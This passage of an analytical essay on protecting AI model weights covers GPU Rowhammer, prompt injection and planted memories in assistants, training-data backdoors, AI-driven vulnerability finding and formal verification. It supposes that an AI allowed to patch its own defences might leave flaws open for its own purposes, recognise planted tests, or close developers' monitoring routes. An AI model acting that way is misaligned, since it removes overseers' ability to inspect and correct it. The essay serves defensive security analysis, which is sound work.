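All four cards use GDDR6 memory. The largest models run mainly on data-centre chips such as the H100 and Blackwell, which use a different type of memory, and neither paper reports attacking them. Hellstrom (2025), in *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards*, reports that both chip generations have error correction built in and switched on. This offers some protection, but attacks on ordinary DDR5 memory have succeeded despite similar built-in correction.

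The attacker also has to run his own program on the victim's GPU. A developer that doesn't share its GPUs and allows only signed programs on them largely prevents this, so the results matter more to customers who rent part of a cheaper card. Those customers could also periodically check the loaded weights against a checksum. An H100 can read its full 80 gigabytes of memory in about 27 milliseconds, so these checks need not slow a model much, but they would catch a fault only after the model had sent some answers.

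### Changing behaviour without changing the weights

A model's answers depend on its input and stored memories as well as on its weights. If an assistant reads an email with hidden instructions, it may follow them as though they came from its user. When this happens, the weights still match the developer's signature, and a protected chip will correctly attest that it is running the approved code.

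The effect can outlast the conversation only if the assistant stores memories. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that documents and web pages could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which then influenced later conversations. Checking the memory against a fixed hash would not help, because an assistant's memory is supposed to change. The software could sign each new entry, which would expose an intruder who edited the stored file. But an assistant that had been fooled would save the planted entry in the normal way, so the entry would have a valid signature.

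The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues treats poisoned training data and malicious inputs as one problem because both arrive in external material. It requires companies to isolate external data until automated checks and human reviewers have cleared it. The draft acknowledges that reliably detecting such content "remains an open research problem" and that the best available defences are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. One of its listed open questions is whether research will ever solve this problem.

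People can review only a small part of the material. At 250 words a minute, reading the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the poisoning study would take one person about 6,500 working years. For inputs the model receives during use, limiting the damage is more practical. An assistant that reads strangers' emails can do less harm if it has no passwords and cannot send money without its user's approval. Recording where each stored memory came from would also let an operator delete everything a malicious page planted.

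If a message manipulated Christiano's digital person, the protection against rewinding would also make it harder to restore that person to an earlier, unmanipulated state.

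## Whether an AI system could find and fix its own weaknesses

Even a developer who gets everything else right will leave some flaws in its defences. Premise 7 is that somebody fixes them before an attacker uses them. Human engineers used to do all of this work, but AI models now find security flaws faster than people can deal with them, so a capable system might look after its own defences. How well it could do so depends on the kind of weakness:

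- Errors in code: a program does something its author never intended, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Anyone who can edit and install the program can fix it, and that could include an AI system.
- Errors in design or specification: the program does exactly what its author asked for, but the author asked for the wrong thing. A system can point this out, but somebody has to decide what the program should do instead.
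- Flaws in silicon and people: an update cannot rewire a chip or make an engineer refuse a bribe.
- Learned susceptibilities: the model obeys instructions hidden in an email, or poisoned training data has given it a backdoor. No line of code is wrong, because the fault is somewhere in the weights, and the usual remedy is more training.

Nearly all the evidence that AI can repair things concerns errors in code.

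### How many flaws AI has found, and how many anyone has fixed

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that in the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, the systems ran on their own for about 143 hours. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These totals combine all seven teams' results, so a single system may have done worse. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found only 37 percent of the planted flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists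 found another 83 flaws in a follow-up round that ended in March 2026.

By then the leading models had moved well ahead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, reports that about 50 organisations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software in a month using Claude Mythos Preview, the model that also found the attack on HAWK. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

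Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91 percent were real flaws, but rated only 62 percent as serious. Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them.

| Search | Flaws | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, planted flaws | 54 found out of 63 | 43 |
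| DARPA final, other flaws | 18 found | 11 |
| Anthropic, serious open-source flaws, to 22 May 2026 | 530 reported | 75 |
| Anthropic, all open-source flaws, to 2 November 2026 | 5,087 reported | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The company's full list of findings, reviewed and unreviewed, was far longer, at 37,966 (Anthropic, 2026). Patching is slow because people have to reproduce each flaw, report it, and write and test a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The true number of patches is probably somewhat higher, since projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many of the reports were recent.

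An AI company should be better at repairing its own code than an overloaded volunteer is at repairing an open-source project. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for companies to scan their own code, companies used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. But AI companies also depend on open-source software. Anthropic's published findings include flaws in the Linux kernel, and in Firecracker and runc, two programs that keep different customers' work apart on shared servers. They also include a flaw in how libgcrypt, a widely used library, implements ML-DSA, one of the new post-quantum signature schemes. The program could write past the end of a block of memory, an error unrelated to the lattice mathematics that ML-DSA is based on.

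Outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The figure measures how often the model raised a false alarm, but premise 7 depends on how many flaws the model missed, which the figure does not measure.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

Searching for weaknesses can't show that none are left, however long the search goes on, but formal verification can, within limits. Suppose a program has room for a message of 100 bytes, and copies an incoming message only after checking that it fits. A tester might try a million messages, but a proof covers every possible one. Every byte the program copies has a position within the message, and the message has at most 100 bytes, so no byte lands outside the space. The person or model writing the proof has to spell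 out each step in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks them all.

The proof also has to describe the machine correctly. Suppose the program adds a 200-byte header to a 100-byte body to get the message's length, and stores the sum in a one-byte counter, which can't hold a number above 255. The counter wraps round to 44, the check passes, and the program copies 300 bytes into a space for 100. A proof that treats the counter as an ordinary whole number will miss this error, but a proof about the machine code has to account for the wraparound.

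For decades, such proofs took too much work to write for nearly all software. The best-known exception is seL4, an operating system kernel with only about 8,700 lines of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts its proof at about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code, and the work at about 20 person-years. At that rate, the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would take about 90,000 person-years.

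In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about a billion lines of proof.

The researchers started from existing tests that feed random inputs to a library and check for crashes. They turned 239 of these tests into statements about every possible input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof establishes that the compiled program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are around 2 to the power 512 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them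 all.

The proofs assume a program that runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V, a type of processor few data centres use. They cover only the parts of each library that the test program calls. They do not show that the library gives correct answers, that its timing doesn't leak secrets, or that another program on the same chip cannot flip a bit in its memory. Claude had to patch some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them, and it found no proof for others.

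The comparison with seL4 therefore makes the new work look stronger than it is, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, which is a far stronger result than showing that it never crashes. But AI produced stronger results within weeks. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to prove secrecy and authentication properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, in the form that runs on Arm processors. The proofs cover how two phones agree on keys and how they recover after an attacker steals a key. Like all proofs of this kind, they assume that the underlying ciphers are secure. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof for x86, the processor type most common in servers. The security firm Zellic believes it is the first published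 proof to cover a complete Linux program from start to finish.

### Why defenders might come out ahead

One reason for optimism is that a finished program has a limited number of flaws, and each one the owner fixes stays fixed unless a later change brings it back. The owner can also search the code for flaws with the best available model before anyone else sees it. Anthropic argued when it launched Glasswing that the skills that make models dangerous in the wrong hands could give defenders a lasting advantage.

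Proof would go further than searching for flaws because it can rule out a whole class of them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70 percent of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, the kind that the October proofs exclude, though the figure originally comes from large programs in the older languages C and C++. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that sells formal verification, argues that if AI makes proofs cheap enough, security may stop depending on patching one flaw after another.

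Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In the model, the extra effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

A simple model shows how the defender's position can get worse before it gets better as both sides improve at finding flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The attacker can use only the flaws he has found and the defender has missed, an average of 100 × p × (1 − p). If p is 10 percent, he has 9 usable flaws on average. That number rises to 25 when p is 50 percent, then falls to 9 at 90 percent and about 1 at 99 percent.

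One usable flaw may be enough for a thief who wants the weights. If the defender fixes 99 percent of the flaws, the thief still has a 63 percent chance of having at least one that works, and the defender has to fix 99.9 percent to get that chance below 10 percent. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the two sides' discoveries as independent. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first will already have fixed many of those the attacker finds.

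Nobody knows how far along this curve software is. In early 2026 it still seemed to be near the beginning, because a better model found ten times as many flaws in Firefox, which experts had been examining for two decades. A system that keeps growing may never reach the end, since new code brings new flaws. A weight enclave has a much better chance of getting there because it runs as little software as possible and changes it rarely.

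### Attackers with the same tools

Attackers have good models too. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins to computer systems in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. AI may have played a part in many of them.

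The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all it had seen. This is good news for an ordinary company, but much weaker evidence that such practice would protect model weights, because the agency was describing the attacks it knew about, and most of those were presumably aimed at easy targets. RAND's experts had warned that few major state attacks become public. A developer guarding weights worth billions has to worry about the few attacks that good practice would not stop.

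Installing patches promptly is also good practice, but many organisations don't do it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes an American health research official who put the average time to patch software in health care at 491 days. Publishing a patch puts anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

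An AI developer can patch its systems much faster than a hospital can, because it controls its own servers and could install a fix on all of them within hours. It can also use defences that do not depend on any particular patch, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, which slows down a thief regardless of which flaw he used to get in.

The backlog is a further risk because it could be stolen. In November, Anthropic's records contained more than 4,000 reported flaws that, as far as it knew, nobody had fixed, and thousands more that it hadn't yet reported. A thief who stole those records wouldn't need a good model to find the flaws. Anthropic publishes only a hash of each finding until the maintainers have had time to act, so that it can later prove what it knew without revealing the details early.

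### What a specification leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may omit something important. One flaw Claude found, in the chat program Rocket.Chat, let anyone become an administrator without logging in. A program can have such a flaw without crashing, so a proof like those from October would not have ruled it out.

Models also write bad specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined a standard set of 161 specifications that researchers use to test how well AI writes verified code, and found 80 of them arguably wrong. The people who made the test had accepted every one. The clearest example in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) is a deliberately false school algebra problem: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) An AI system translated this into formal language but specified that x was a whole number.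 No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. The same thing could happen with a security property, especially since a model that has to produce a proof can make the task easier by weakening the statement it has to prove.

Verified software can still fail because of an error in a layer beneath the verified part. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, criticised the makers of libcrux, a formally verified library that includes both of NIST's main post-quantum schemes. A bug in a lower layer of basic processor operations had corrupted the library's results. The makers accurately stated that the bug was in this lower layer, but that did little to reassure users whose encryption had gone wrong. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*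 that developers of verified code should resist simplifying what their proofs guarantee, and should state the specifications and assumptions they rely on.

The best reply to all this is that a specification is much shorter than the proof or the program, so people can concentrate on getting it right. The Signal proofs run to 6.5 million lines but depend on 26,000 lines that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read those 26,000 lines in about 130 hours, but reading the proofs would take 16 working years. Reviewers can read a specification without understanding it, and the 80 faulty specifications had passed human review. Still, it is easier to check a small document repeatedly, with several experts and several different models, than to look for flaws everywhere.

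### Chips and weights

No patch can change the memory encryption in existing Intel processors or the secret seed in AMD's Milan chips. A capable AI system could detect a flaw in either, stop using the affected feature and wait for better hardware, which takes years. It could also help verify the next chip's design before anyone manufactures it. But a proof that a circuit's logic is correct does not cover the physics of the finished chip, and Rowhammer attacks work on memory whose logical design has no errors.

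Human weaknesses are no easier to fix, though an AI system might notice that an engineer's requests have changed. The system might also do some of the engineers' work, so that fewer of them need access.

A model's learned weaknesses are the hardest for it to repair. Developers can train a model to resist one kind of malicious instruction, but they cannot yet prove that it will resist the next, because nobody can define mathematically which instructions a model should ignore. A model that searches itself for a backdoor uses the same weights that contain the backdoor, and whoever planted it could have trained the model to overlook it. An independent model would be better suited to the search, but it would still miss the kinds of backdoor that cryptographers have proved undetectable.

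The practical approach is to prove properties of the software around the model rather than of its weights. A developer might verify that the software running an assistant can never send money without a person's approval, whatever the model writes. An attacker could still fool the model just as easily, but would achieve less by doing so.

### Whether anyone can trust the tools

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a way to hide a backdoor where nobody reading the source code would find it. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code. Thompson imagined a compiler that adds a secret password whenever it translates the login program. An inspector could find this trick by reading the compiler's source code. But a compiler is also a program that has to be compiled, so Thompson's compiler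 recognises when it is translating a new version of itself and inserts both tricks. The programmer can then delete them from the source code, and they will survive in every later version. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not create themselves.

An AI system that repairs its own software relies on a compiler, a proof checker and the processor that runs them, and a flaw in any of these could hide other flaws.

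The American computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a good defence against the compiler trick. An inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler contains the same trick. To evade the check, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler that an inspector might choose.

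Proofs about machine code also avoid the problem, because they describe what the processor will run and so do not depend on trusting the compiler. This is one of the main reasons Leip gives for working with machine code, as the October and November projects also did.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that a model's tendency to make things up does no harm when it writes proofs, because the proof checker, a small, verified program, rejects every invalid one. This works well against honest mistakes, but *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* disputes that it works against somebody trying to get a false proof accepted. People built these tools for mathematicians who wanted correct proofs, and a model that generates a billion lines of proof has many chances to hit a bug in the checker. Running the same proof through two checkers written by different people would help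 a great deal.

Each of these measures reduces the owner's need for trust, but none eliminates it, because the last checker has to run on some chip that the owner must trust.

### Letting a system change its own defences

A patch that takes 45 minutes to write is of limited use if approval takes two weeks. Operators will face pressure to let the system install its own fixes, especially when the attacker's software also runs around the clock.

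An AI system with permission to install fixes to its own defences can also install anything else. The SolarWinds attackers reached thousands of organisations through updates those organisations trusted. An outsider who can influence the AI system, perhaps through a malicious bug report, might get it to remove a protection and sign the change itself. The system might also leave a flaw open for its own purposes, even if nearly all the flaws it does report are real. An owner could test for this by planting flaws, as DARPA did, and seeing which ones the system reports, though a capable model might recognise the test.

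Verification partly solves this problem. Chaudhuri and colleagues' agents could write any proof, but people approved the specification, and a separate gatekeeper accepted only proofs that met it. A developer could treat patches the same way, letting the system change any code at any speed, provided a checker outside its control confirmed that the new version still met a specification the system could not edit. The developer would then need to guard the specification and the checker, both of which are small.

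The specification's requirements would matter a great deal to the owner. A security engineer would regard a debugging port, a detailed log and an emergency administrator account as weaknesses because an intruder could use them, but a developer also uses them to see what its system is doing. A system instructed to close every route by which anyone could read its running state would, if it did the job properly, close the developer's routes too. This could happen without anyone intending it, and each individual change might look like an improvement.

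The owner can keep access to the system by writing it into the specification, but must then guard that way in for as long as the system runs. An owner who wants to be able to retrain a faulty model cannot also have a system that no human can alter.

### Redundancy and deliberate interference

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that if AI systems could do everything people can do, they could maintain themselves and run an institution that pursued a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper focuses on whether this would be feasible rather than how likely or desirable it is.

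The first step in the argument is to show that the goals would survive as information. Storage devices make errors, but redundancy can correct them. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of every bit at separate sites, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping per year. If the institution compares the copies once a year and keeps the majority value, a bit is lost only if two of its copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹². A file the size of Kimi K3's weights would still pick up about 37 errors a year. Comparing the copies daily would reduce that to one error in ten years, and more copies or better codes could make errors arbitrarily rare.

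Even if a file is preserved intact, the systems using it might stop acting as intended, because they have to learn about a changing world and what they learn might gradually change their goals. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several remedies. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start a fresh copy with the original values and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also take a majority vote among many copies with slightly different experiences. If 11 copies each had an independent 10 percent chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time.

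These methods work against accidents, but some of them help an attacker. If someone alters two of the three stored copies, the repair process will overwrite the third with his version, unless the institution also checks a signature. A majority vote gives no protection if all 11 copies have the same backdoor, since they will all fail on the same input. Resetting a system erases any manipulation, but also lets an attacker make the repeated attempts that Christiano's protection against rewinding was meant to prevent.

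*AGI and Lock-in* relies more on power than on cryptography or redundancy to protect against deliberate interference. It assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, whose loyal AI systems far outnumber everyone else. Such an institution could watch all possible opponents closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a rival of similar strength. The paper's main exception is an alien civilisation that was already stronger when the two met.

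Given that assumption, the conclusion is fairly plausible. It applies much less to an AI company, or even a state, whose rivals have comparable models and budgets. Those rivals could study its defences for years and attack several sites at once. The company or state would also have to decide how many copies of the weights to keep, because each extra copy makes them harder to destroy but easier to steal.
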